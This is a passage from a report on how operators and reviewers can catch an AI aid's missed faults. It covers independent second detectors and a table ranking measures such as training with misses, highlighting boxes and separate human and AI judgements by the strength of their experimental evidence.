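The second detector is clearly worthwhile only if it catches most of what the first one misses. Two models that read the same vibration sensor may well miss the same faults. A microphone or an oil-particle counter is more likely to detect something different and to qualify as part of an independent protection layer. Wiczorek and Meyer argue similarly that a person and an aid should share a decision only if they use different information or judge it differently.

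### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how directly and how well experiments support them as a way to catch more misses.

| Measure | Measured effect on the AI's misses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing misses in training | 18% overlooked the first miss, instead of 80% | 23 students, simulated aid |
| Boxes around the AI's findings | 21% of missed cancers overlooked, instead of 33% | Five radiologists, simulated AI |
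| Separate human and AI judgements | Catch rate unknown; total cancer detection about the same | Radiologists, working AI |
| Graded alerts | None shown; fewer wrong decisions after alerts | 60 people, simulated alarm |
| Stating error rates | None shown; less checking with predictive values | Mostly students, simulated aids |
| Showing the AI's reasoning | No improvement with the more reliable aid | 193 people, simulated aid |
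| Graded silence, scheduled checks, test hazards, self-monitoring, range warnings, second detectors | Calculated here, not measured | – |

Only separate judgement has been tested in a trial with both professionals and a working AI, and that trial was in breast screening. Training with misses has the clearest effect, but that effect was found in students who faced their first test miss soon after the training. A plant could test this training cheaply on its own simulator by including a miss in the training of half its operators and comparing how many in each group catch another one several months later.

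The measures in the last row need different kinds of testing. Test hazards and scheduled checks work only if operators respond to them as intended, so they need trials with people. Engineers can test a self-monitoring signal or a second detector largely without operators, by disconnecting a sensor or replaying recorded faults and seeing whether a warning appears.
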